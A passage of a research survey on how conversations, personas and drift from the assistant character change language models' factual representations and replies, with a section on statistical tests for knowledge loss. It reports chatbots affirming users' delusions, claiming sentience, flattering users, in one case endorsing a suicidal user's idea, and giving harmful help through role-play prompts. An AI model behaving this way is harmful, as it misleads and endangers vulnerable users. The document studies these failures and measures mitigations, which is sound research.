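Stories had much less effect than the conversations. After writing a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the model represented the relevant facts almost as before. A story about a conscious language model also named Gemma shifted the margin somewhat more.

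The reversals were strongest in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. The smallest model may have been worse at following the conversation. The reversals appeared in nearly all the layers where a probe could reliably read factuality, so they don't depend on the choice of one layer.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

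| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Where the probe reads | End of a statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply |
| Claims tested | Beliefs typical of an era | Claims related to the conversation |
| Probe's training data | Plain statements outside a chat | Answers in a chat, with and without the opposite-day prompt |
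| Context | A persona prompt, biographical facts or fine-tuning | A conversation of several turns |

The position of the claim could matter because a model playing Darwin might represent a statement made to Darwin in the user's turn differently from one Darwin makes in the model's turn. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they scored statements in the model's own turn, so position alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

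The choice of claims is a more likely explanation. The prompt for Darwin doesn't mention the aether, whereas the conversation about chakras contains many assertions about them. Lampinen and colleagues also found that general facts, which nobody had discussed, kept a positive margin. Perhaps a context reverses the margin only for claims that it supports strongly, and merely naming a character doesn't give any of them enough support.

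The prompting experiment by Slocum and colleagues fits this explanation. They used the same Llama model as Sturgeon and colleagues but argued at length for one false fact in the prompt, and the probe's output reversed without any conversation. The reversal therefore doesn't require a long exchange, though one may still help by giving the model more opportunities to assert the claim in its own voice.

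### What a truth probe may be tracking

The probes may also explain some of the disagreement. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested existing probes on 15 personas who deny established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. Most of the prompts were very short, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." They kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants and incorrectly in character, which left 8,916 responses from three models.

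At first, each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could score well by telling the prompts apart. To prevent this, the team placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and one below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

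Several probes then failed. One method reads the model's activations at its reply to the question "Did you lie?" On Llama 3.3 70B, the method's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the persona prompt. That makes some sense, because a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is being insincere.

Another test separated truth from following instructions. The prompt asked for only the sum of 7 and 6, in square brackets. The researchers then supplied either the right answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square brackets. On Llama, all but one of the existing probes tended to rate the wrong answer in square brackets as more truthful. The remaining probe's scores were reversed on several of the other tests.

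Von Klinski and colleagues then improved a standard truth probe one step at a time. These are its scores on Llama:

| Version of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain statements, read at the statement's last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Same training data, read at the end of the reply | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
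| Trained on chat-formatted statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The forced-opposite questions told the model to give the wrong answer, for example to always answer "No" when the right answer was "Yes". The false answer therefore followed the instruction and was also more probable, so the probe could not use either property as a substitute for truth.

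Reading at a different token raised the score from 0.628 to 0.900, so the readout position can matter a lot. The weakest version in the table resembles Sturgeon and colleagues' probe but read from layer 18. Their main results come from layer 56, where their probe still works in a chat.

The improved probe suggests that a short persona prompt leaves the difference between true and false largely intact. It did worst on fictional characters. In Gemma 3 27B, its score for the wizard was only 0.693, perhaps because the model's knowledge of well-documented fictional worlds is hard to separate from its knowledge of the real one. (One of the questions was whether a winged horse is a living animal.)

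Gemma 3 27B is also the model in which Lampinen and colleagues found reversals. The improved probe scored 0.900 on this model, averaged over all 15 personas, when both answers followed the persona prompt. Both teams had trained their probes on examples in which the instructions called for false answers, so obedience to an explicit instruction is unlikely to explain why one probe kept working and the other reversed. More likely explanations are the conversation, the claims it supported and the token where each team read the activations.

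A probe could still be tracking the answer the model would be expected to give at that point in the conversation. The opposite-day examples train a probe to ignore one explicit instruction to answer falsely, but not to ignore expectations that build up gradually, as when a model has spent several turns praising the power of chakras. The margins closely match the model's own answers, which could be because the probe tracks expected answers or because the network has come to represent the claims as true.

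In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the prompt told it to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe trained on all these situations together worked well in each of them, so the failure of an ordinary probe doesn't show that the network no longer represents what is true.

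However, a signal that a probe can read may not affect what the model says. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that surrounding sentences often changed a probe's output even when they had no bearing on whether the statement was true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe's score is not necessarily a degree of belief. A classifier can learn to separate true statements from false ones without measuring how confident the model is in either. A lift of 0.28 therefore doesn't mean that the model has become 28 percentage points more confident.

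### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would use one model and one set of claims, such as Gemma 3 27B and the questions about chakras, and vary the other conditions separately. It would need four contexts:

- a short persona prompt for someone who believes in chakras
- a long conversation in which the model plays this person and makes the claims
- an equally long conversation in which the model plays the same person but discusses other subjects
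- an equally long exchange in which the model writes a story containing the same claims

After each context, the researchers would place the claims both in the user's turn and in the model's reply. They would read the activations at the end of the user's statement, at the word "Yes" or "No", and at the end of the model's reply. They would apply three probes at each position: one trained on plain statements, one trained with opposite-day examples, and one trained with the forced-opposite questions.

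If asserting the claims causes the reversal, all three probes should reverse after the conversation about chakras but not after the one about other subjects. If playing the character for long enough is sufficient, they should reverse after both. If the probe trained with forced-opposite questions stays correct where the others reverse, the earlier result probably reflected the answer the conversation called for. If the reversal appears only at "Yes" or "No", it may have more to do with answering than with the claim.

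The experiment should also test whether the signal affects the answer. Patching in activations from a neutral run just before the model replies would show whether the correct answer returns. In a related test, Lampinen and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations before the answer in a direction that normally made it say "Yes" more often. The push still had that effect after the conversation about consciousness, but it made Gemma say "Yes" less often after the one about chakras. Because an intervention's effect can depend on the conversation, the patching test would need a control in each context.

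### Roles and beliefs

Lampinen and colleagues interpret their reversals as role-play rather than changes in what the model knows or believes. The idea comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character. People can then use everyday words such as "believes" for the character without treating the model as a person. Shanahan, a co-author of Lampinen's, also writes on Imperial College London's *Large Language Models* page that a model can be seen as playing many roles at once.

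The swings during the argument about consciousness support this interpretation, since a persuaded model should not switch positions every time the speaker changes. The weak effect of stories also supports it, because the model narrates a story's events without taking a position on them. The similar results for replayed and original conversations are consistent with it too, because either can show the model which role it is playing.

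However, the role-play interpretation fits the opposite result about as well. Role-play could mean that the model states a character's claims while still representing them as false, in which case a probe would continue to mark them as false, or that the model's representations change to fit the character, in which case the probe would mark them as true. Since the interpretation can explain both results, neither supports it much unless it also predicts when each should occur.

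The role-play explanation predicts that the reversal will disappear when the role ends, and Lampinen and colleagues have some evidence on this. At the end of the conversation about chakras, they added a turn in which the user told the model it was being evaluated and asked it to review its earlier replies. The scripted reply criticised those replies for reinforcing misleading ideas. The margin moved a long way back toward the correct answers but did not become positive. A model playing a critic of the chakra claims should represent them as false, so either the old role had not fully ended or role-play is not the whole explanation.

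In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents", which have something like beliefs ("quasi-beliefs") and belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole. On this view, the quasi-agent in the conversation about chakras might really have changed its quasi-beliefs, even though the same model would answer correctly in a new conversation. The argument about consciousness is harder to describe this way, because both sides speak within one conversation.

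These accounts differ on what should count as a belief, and a probe can't settle that question. Under all of them, though, a change within one conversation need not be a change in the model as a whole.

### What "switched off" can mean

A conversation does not change a model's weights, so it cannot delete a fact from them. If a role stops the model from using a fact, it can do so only by changing how the network uses its weights while the role is in the context. The model might fail to retrieve the fact, retrieve it but represent it as false, or retrieve it and then say something else.

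The probes can't distinguish all of these possibilities because they are applied to a statement or answer already in the text. They test whether the model recognises a true answer, not whether it would have retrieved that answer on its own. A model playing a flat-earther may recognise "The Earth is round" as true without having retrieved that fact before answering. Recognition seems to survive short persona prompts, but nobody has shown whether retrieval does. After the conversation about chakras, even recognition appeared to reverse, if the probe was tracking truth.

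Unlike role-play prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Persona fine-tuning seems to leave most factual knowledge in place, but after Open Character Training or fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment, a model may treat a false claim as true in every context. It would then be wrong to describe the fact as "switched off", because there may be no neutral context in which the model can still use it.

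A model that affirms the aether after being told to play Darwin is only following instructions. If the user never asked for a character who believes in chakras and the model took on that role during the conversation, its errors about chakras are closer to suppression in the strict sense.

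## Long conversations and drift from the assistant character

A model can also take on a role that nobody assigned. In persona drift, it gradually moves away from its trained assistant character during a conversation. If the new character is less likely to question the user, the model may stop using facts it still has.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. During pretraining, a model learns to continue all kinds of text, so it has to predict what many different people and fictional characters would say. Post-training then favours and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what this character is like. This would explain emergent misalignment, since someone who hides security flaws in code is more likely than most people to be malicious. If the prompts ask for insecure code, the same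 code is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions, and the wider misbehaviour doesn't appear.

A conversation can provide this kind of evidence too. Marks and colleagues cite findings that training, system prompts and examples in the prompt all shift traits such as sycophancy through the same internal directions. On this account, a conversation that reads like one with a mystic makes the model more likely to reply as a mystic would.

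The account also separates what the network knows from what the character says. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. Marks and colleagues think their account allows for both kinds of error, so it is hard to refute with factual mistakes alone. They apply it to a case where Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the network was combining two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one knowledgeable and one that answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions. A simple bias toward "no" would explain the reply about as well. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

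### Measuring distance from the assistant character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that shows how far it is from its default character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all answering without a chain of reasoning. The procedure had four steps:

- With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
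- Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. It also answered the questions as itself.
- A judge model identified the replies that actually played the role, and the team discarded the rest.
- The team averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in the remaining replies to get a vector for each role.

The Assistant Axis is a difference between two averages:

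axis = average vector for default replies − average vector for fully role-played replies

A reply's position is the projection of its activations onto this axis. A high value means the reply resembles the model's ordinary assistant replies.

This direction is also close to the one along which the role vectors vary most, which the team found using principal component analysis. In all three models, this first component had characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, with the default Assistant very near the consultants' end. On the other leading components, the Assistant was somewhere in the middle.

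Moving a model's activations along the axis changes its character. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger, it normally still introduced itself as a language model. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. They also pushed base models toward the Assistant end, which made the models more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants. This supports the claim that post-training selects a kind of character the network already contains.

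However, the axis captures only part of the network's activity. In ordinary chats, all the persona components together explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably includes the subject matter and wording of the reply, so a model could move far along the axis without losing any facts.

### Messages that cause drift

To see when models drift, Lu and colleagues had three frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects for every pairing of user model and tested model. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant end when helping with code or writing. They drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

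The researchers then grouped about 15,000 user messages by meaning. Replies were furthest from the Assistant end after messages in which users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, or demanded to know what its experience was like. Requests to write in a particular voice had a similar effect. Bounded tasks, technical questions, edits and how-to questions kept the model in its usual character.

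The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message. If so, much of what looks like accumulated drift may be a series of reactions to increasingly unusual messages, and a practical request should bring the model back. In one of their conversations, a series of requests for explanations returned Qwen from an assigned role to its normal range. But the latest message was the only predictor in these regressions, and it depends on what was said before it, so the results don't rule out a separate effect of the earlier conversation.

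### A distressed user and activation capping

In one test conversation, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. At first the model replied cautiously that its primary goal was to provide assistance. As its position on the axis slowly fell, it told the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, the model endorsed the idea and missed a clear emergency.

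Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far from the Assistant end. At each chosen layer, the method applies this rule:

new vector = old vector − v × min(position − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The team set τ near the Assistant's average position, so the method probably adjusts many ordinary replies as well as drifting ones.

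With capping, Llama still engaged with the user but suggested contact with other people, and it identified the later messages as signs of serious distress. Capping had a similar effect on Qwen in a conversation with a user who believed they were awakening a conscious AI and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told this user, "You're not losing touch with reality." The capped version hedged its claims about consciousness and didn't reinforce the user's belief.

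Capping also reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use role-play to obtain harmful help. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same or rose slightly. These results may be a little optimistic, because the team used the same tests to choose which layers to cap and where to set τ. The evidence on distressed and deluded users is weaker, because it comes from a handful of individual conversations.

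### Whether drift explains lost critical checks

The experiments show that certain messages move a model along the axis and that holding it in place can change its replies. Models are also more likely to answer a harmful question when their previous reply was further from the Assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance isn't the only influence, since the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers.

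Lu and colleagues did not test whether a model's recall gets worse as it drifts, so the link to factual knowledge is an inference. The stable general-knowledge scores show only that capping does little damage to recall. Drift might help explain why warm models make more errors with sad users, since emotional disclosure moves models along the axis, but the study of warm models did not measure their position on it. If the conversation that reversed the factuality markings for chakras also caused persona drift, most of the model's general knowledge remained usable.

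*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) provides a more direct test. Simulated users made delusional claims to Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. In conversation, the models affirmed claims that they criticised correctly when shown the claims alone. We would expect this pattern from suppression, although the samples were small and most of the interventions used only Haiku.

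Luthra also tried to restore the criticism during the conversation. The model pushed back explicitly when told to be honest, when told that its replies had made the user more confident, and when asked to assess its own behaviour. Each time, it went back to affirming the claims within a few turns of the user returning to the original subject. Removing the emotional and existential content had no clear effect, which counts slightly against the idea that emotional disclosure disables the checks.

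Luthra suspects that the model's earlier affirmations make further affirmations more likely, but this remains untested. The relapses fit this explanation, but they would also fit Lu and colleagues' finding about the latest message, because the model relapsed when the user resumed the original line of conversation. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the user's messages and replacing the model's earlier affirmations with neutral replies.

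The model's assumptions about what the user wants may also change. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state their assumptions about the user during simulated 20-turn conversations, many of them on delusional themes. The assumption that the user wanted emotional support, companionship or a sense of belonging grew steadily in all the models. A model that treats a claim as a request for support has less reason to check it, much as a model that treats a request as a writing task often leaves a false premise uncorrected. However, the stated assumptions may not drive the replies.

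### Changes in stated views and actions

Accumulated context can change a model's answers without any sign that its character has changed. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. They also measured the models' actions with tasks in which each choice of tool implied a position.

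In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma, or argued for and against complying with a risky request. In the reading condition, a model read up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures, then answered survey questions about policies such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of views and actions that changed.

| Model | Views, after debate | Actions, after debate | Views, after reading | Actions, after reading |
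|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 25.6% |

GPT-5 changed its stated view in up to 72.7% of cases when another model spent ten rounds trying to persuade it. In tests of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, most of the change in views came in the first few rounds, while actions continued to change as the conversation went on. Someone who checked only the models' stated views could therefore miss later changes in their actions. After a debate, Claude's actions also changed considerably more often than its views.

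Some of these changes may be random variation. GPT-5's stated political views changed only 1.7% of the time after it researched a topic on the web, so its answers to the survey questions seem fairly stable, but the same may not be true of its answers to the moral and safety questions. The two models had also initially disagreed on the safety questions, so their answers to those were probably easier to shift.

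The study shows that context can alter a model's later judgments and actions. These changes are not suppression as defined here, because most of the questions have no agreed factual answer and the models read arguments that might justify a change of mind. Showing that context makes a model neglect a known fact would require a different test.

### Chat logs from users with delusions

Real conversations can be far longer than those in these experiments. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Another model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as whether the chatbot endorsed a delusion or dismissed evidence against it. People checked a sample of its labels and found 77.9% of them correct.

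The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and in 21.2% they claimed or implied that they were sentient. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. Conversations also tended to continue for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to send and receive them.

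Safety responses were inconsistent. After 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. (The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33%.)

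These logs come from some very bad cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often such cases occur. OpenAI made this point in its response, reported by Business Standard (2026), and added that the results don't reflect its newest models. Futurism notes that most of the logs came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The logs also don't include neutral questions about the same claims, so we can't tell whether the chatbot would have rejected those claims if someone had asked about them plainly.

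### Replaying the conversations with newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the logs to test other models. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 of the users. At each user message, the model being tested read the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers scored the reply but did not add it to the conversation, so every model replied to the same messages.

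The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, in 86.2% of these replies. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%. Much of that gap exists because the researchers picked conversations in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same material, its rate was 50.3%, which is a fairer baseline for judging GPT-5.4's improvement. Newer or larger models were not always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, for example, was 64.1%.

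The team also varied how much of the earlier conversation the model could see. With 350 earlier messages added, the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. To check whether the model was just copying bad replies in the added messages, the researchers adjusted for how often the same behaviour had already appeared. Each 100 extra messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 points and reduced discouragement of harm by about 4 points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. Luthra's explanation may therefore be part of the answer, but a longer context seems to affect behaviour in other ways too.

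A written chain of reasoning from Qwen3.5-397B suggests how a model can keep a fact but set it aside. In a conversation about AI sentience, the model wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. It often justified such replies by mistakenly treating the conversation as fiction or role-play, when the users had reported real delusions.

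A weakness of the replay method is that the earlier replies came from a different chatbot, usually GPT-4o, and a newer model might never have let the conversation reach that point. The researchers acknowledge this and also note that they tested models without the memory features or system prompts of real products.

### Why length does not always make things worse

A model's checks can hold up through a long conversation. In the experiment that Hedrih describes, most models kept rejecting a false statement through 50 repetitions. In a study from the City University of New York and King's College London, described in 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, but newer ChatGPT and Claude models held back. According to Developments Today's *Researchers tested whether leading chatbots escalate or defuse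 apparent psychosis*, the safer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as the conversation went on. A longer conversation gives a model more evidence that something is wrong, but the model has to use it. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that the study covered only five models and used a script that adapted to their replies, so the models didn't all face the same conversation.

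The premises a model has accepted may matter more than the length of the conversation. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) counted how many turns in a row a model had accepted the user's premises, then measured how strongly it intervened for the user's safety at risky moments. Longer runs of acceptance were correlated with weaker intervention when the user was delusional (−0.44), but with slightly stronger intervention when the user was distressed and not delusional (+0.26). A model that accepts a delusion no longer has a reason to intervene, but it can usually accept a distressed person's account of their day without doing harm. Because these are correlations, a model that was less cautious from the start could produce both the acceptance and the weak intervention.

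In the same study, 73–81% of the open models' emotionally validating replies to delusional users also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. The figure was below 5% for the two proprietary models, so a model can validate someone's feelings without agreeing with their beliefs.

### Reminding the model at every turn

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who updates their beliefs based on what a sycophantic chatbot tells them. Even this user can spiral into false beliefs. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts and warning the user about sycophancy both help, but neither removes the risk. A chatbot that can't invent facts can presumably still mislead by choosing which true things to mention.

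*AI Psychosis* (2026) simulated conversations in which GPT-5 played users by imitating the style of their past posts, and GPT-5 and two small open models replied. In one version, the replying model's system prompt included a numerical score for how delusional the user's latest message was and an instruction to respond accordingly. This substantially reduced the escalation of delusional language.

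The reminder may have worked better than Luthra's corrections because the model received a new score with every message, whereas a single correction gets further away as the conversation continues. The studies used different users and measures, so this comparison is speculative. The reminder's effect was also measured by the language of a user simulated by GPT-5, which may calm down more readily than a person with a fixed belief. In a real product, another system would have to produce the score, and a mistaken high score could lead the model to treat an unusual but true claim as a delusion.

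## Tests that detect context-dependent loss of knowledge

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot makes more factual mistakes when users are upset. A useful test needs separate controls for questions the model could never answer, answers that change from one run to the next, and errors that any extra sentence would cause. If the developer only sent the chatbot 1,000 questions from sad users and counted the errors, the count would include all three.

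### Building the test

The developer first has to find out what the model knows by asking each question plainly, several times and in more than one wording. Each attempt should be in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

The next step is to add one frame and change nothing else. A message that combines sadness, a wrong suggestion and a word limit might lead to a large loss, but nobody could tell which part caused it. For example, in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay a conversation with a question, an answer and one line of pushback, then replay it with only the pushback deleted. Their results come from about 760,000 replays with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

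A framed message is also longer than a plain question, and extra text can lower accuracy whatever its content. A third version of each question should therefore replace the frame with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the frame is "My dog died this morning and I can't stop crying", the control could be "I painted my fence this morning and it's nearly dry". Length can't then explain a difference in accuracy between the framed and control versions.

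A single sentence about a dog still doesn't represent sadness well, so tests also have to vary the wording of the frame. Huang and Zhang found that on moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for the stated opinion and 22 for the mild dispute. Across ten models, the ranking under stated opinions had almost no correlation with the ranking under challenges that proposed no answer, so a developer who tested only one kind of pushback could easily choose the wrong model. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

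Tests should also introduce the frame at different turns, because its effect may fade or build up. The control for this is an equally long conversation about an unrelated topic.

Tests should score falsehoods, silence and refusals separately. If an upset user asks for a paragraph about the Titanic and says it sank in 1911, the model might repeat the date (a falsehood), leave it out (silence), decline to write the paragraph (a refusal) or correct the date to 1912. Counting the first three together would hide whether a model misleads upset users or just comforts them without answering.

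Automated judges usually do this sorting, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes the concern that researchers rarely validate them against human judgment. People should check a sample from each setting separately, because a judge that grades plain answers well may do worse on consoling ones. Reading only the first token of a reply to a multiple-choice question can misidentify the model's answer. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that the first token disagreed with the full answer on up to a fifth of prompts. On yes-or-no questions, Huang and Zhang found that pressure often pushed models toward the word "no", whichever verdict it stood for. Each of these questions should therefore come in two versions, one where the right answer is "yes" and one where it is "no".

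Finally, the developer asks the question again in a new conversation, without the frame. The model should then give the correct answer again. If it doesn't, the model probably never knew the fact reliably, or the provider changed the model during the test.

A more informative test is to ask again in the same conversation after the user has moved on from the dog. If the model now answers correctly, the loss depended on the latest message. If it doesn't, something earlier in the conversation is still affecting the model. That could be its own wrong answer, so it helps to run another version with that answer removed.

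### A worked example

Suppose the developer asks 1,000 questions once in each setting and gets these results:

| | Right in the frame | Wrong in the frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when neutral | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Wrong when neutral | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The model missed 120 of the 800 questions it had originally answered correctly, a suppression rate of 15%. Accuracy fell only from 80% to 74% because the model also correctly answered 60 questions it had missed, which offset half of the loss.

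The developer then repeats the neutral questions, and the model misses 40 of the same 800. This 5% loss occurs without a frame, so the frame accounts for the remaining 10 percentage points. If the model misses 56 of the 800, or 7%, in the version with the fence, then adding any sentence accounts for two of those 10 points and the sad sentence accounts for the other eight.

Losses on a plain rerun can be much larger than 5%. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items on the first run and 8 on the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 items, so it missed four of the nine flaws it had caught the first time. On another set of 20 flawed items, it changed only one verdict. Because the noise can differ this much between sets, the developer needs to measure it on the questions in use.

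Random variation in a model's answers can also be mistaken for sensitivity to how a question is presented. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared how often models changed their answers when multiple-choice options were reordered and when the questions were just repeated. Reordering changed answers clearly more often than repetition in only one model, GPT-6 Luna.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, checks whether a difference between paired results is larger than chance would produce. It ignores the 820 questions that had the same result in both settings and looks only at the 180 that changed. If the frame had no effect on accuracy, each of those would be equally likely to change in either direction, and we would expect about 90 losses and 90 gains. The statistic is:

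(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = (120 − 60)² / 180 = 20

Without a real effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in 5% of tests and reach 20 in fewer than one in 100,000. When fewer than about 25 questions change, this approximation is poor and an exact binomial calculation is safer.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because some questions are much harder than others. Joshi and colleagues, for example, estimated that differences between questions accounted for about half the variation in their results. If the developer had ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as separate samples of 1,000, the equivalent statistic would have been only about 10. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that comparing models on a public leaderboard with a paired test typically took less than half as many questions as the usual unpaired formula required.

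The formula Kotawala uses also gives the number of questions a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level:

questions needed = 7.85 × (share that change − gap²) / gap²

In the example, 18% of the questions change and the gap is 0.06, so about 385 questions would be enough. Detecting a gap of 0.02 with the same share of changes would take about 3,500. These figures assume that the questions are independent. If the 1,000 questions are 250 facts in four wordings each, the test has less power than 1,000 independent questions would give, and the analysis should treat all the wordings of a fact as one group.

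McNemar's test on the 120 and 60 is a test of accuracy, though, and can miss suppression completely. If the frame had lost 120 questions and gained 120 others, the statistic would be zero and the suppression rate would still be 15%. To test for suppression, the developer should compare the frame with the neutral rerun on the 800 questions that the model first got right. Suppose 20 questions were wrong both times. Then 100 were wrong only in the frame and 20 only in the rerun:

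(100 − 20)² / 120 = 53.3

This is strong evidence that the frame causes losses beyond the ordinary noise.

Running each question several times also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise was typically larger in paired comparisons of models, and averaging several runs reduces it. On a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect only gaps of about 11 points or more, while pairing and averaging together lower this threshold to 2–4 points. McNemar's test works only when each question is scored right or wrong, so averaged scores require a paired t-test or a bootstrap, which resamples the questions many times.

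### Why one correct run overstates the loss

The model misses 40 questions in the rerun because the developer chose the 800 it had answered correctly on the first run. Suppose the full set contains 720 questions that the model always gets right, 160 that it gets right half the time and 120 that it never gets right. On the first run it answers 720 + 80, or 800, correctly. On the second it misses about 40 of the 80 it got right by chance, even though nothing has changed.

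On a rerun, the model also correctly answers about 40 of the 80 unstable questions it missed the first time, which keeps accuracy at 80%. This variation accounts for most of the 60 questions the model gained in the frame. Beyond what a rerun would produce, the frame caused 80 losses and 20 gains, a net loss of 60 questions that accounts for the whole fall in accuracy.

A stricter screen removes most of the problem if its threshold is high enough. If the developer asks each question eight times and keeps those with at least five right answers, about 58 of the 160 unstable questions still pass, and the loss on a rerun falls only from 5% to 3.7%. If the developer requires at least seven right answers, about six pass and the loss is 0.4%. The developer then has to measure the baseline on fresh runs, because the screening runs were used to select the questions.

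Another option is to count only repeatable changes. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), which examines how changing a document collection alters a system's answers, counts a flip as stable only when two answers agree within each condition and differ between conditions. Under this rule, a question would count as suppressed if the model got it right twice in the neutral setting and wrong twice in the frame. An unstable question has a one-in-sixteen chance of meeting this standard by chance, so the 160 unstable questions would produce about ten false cases instead of 40.

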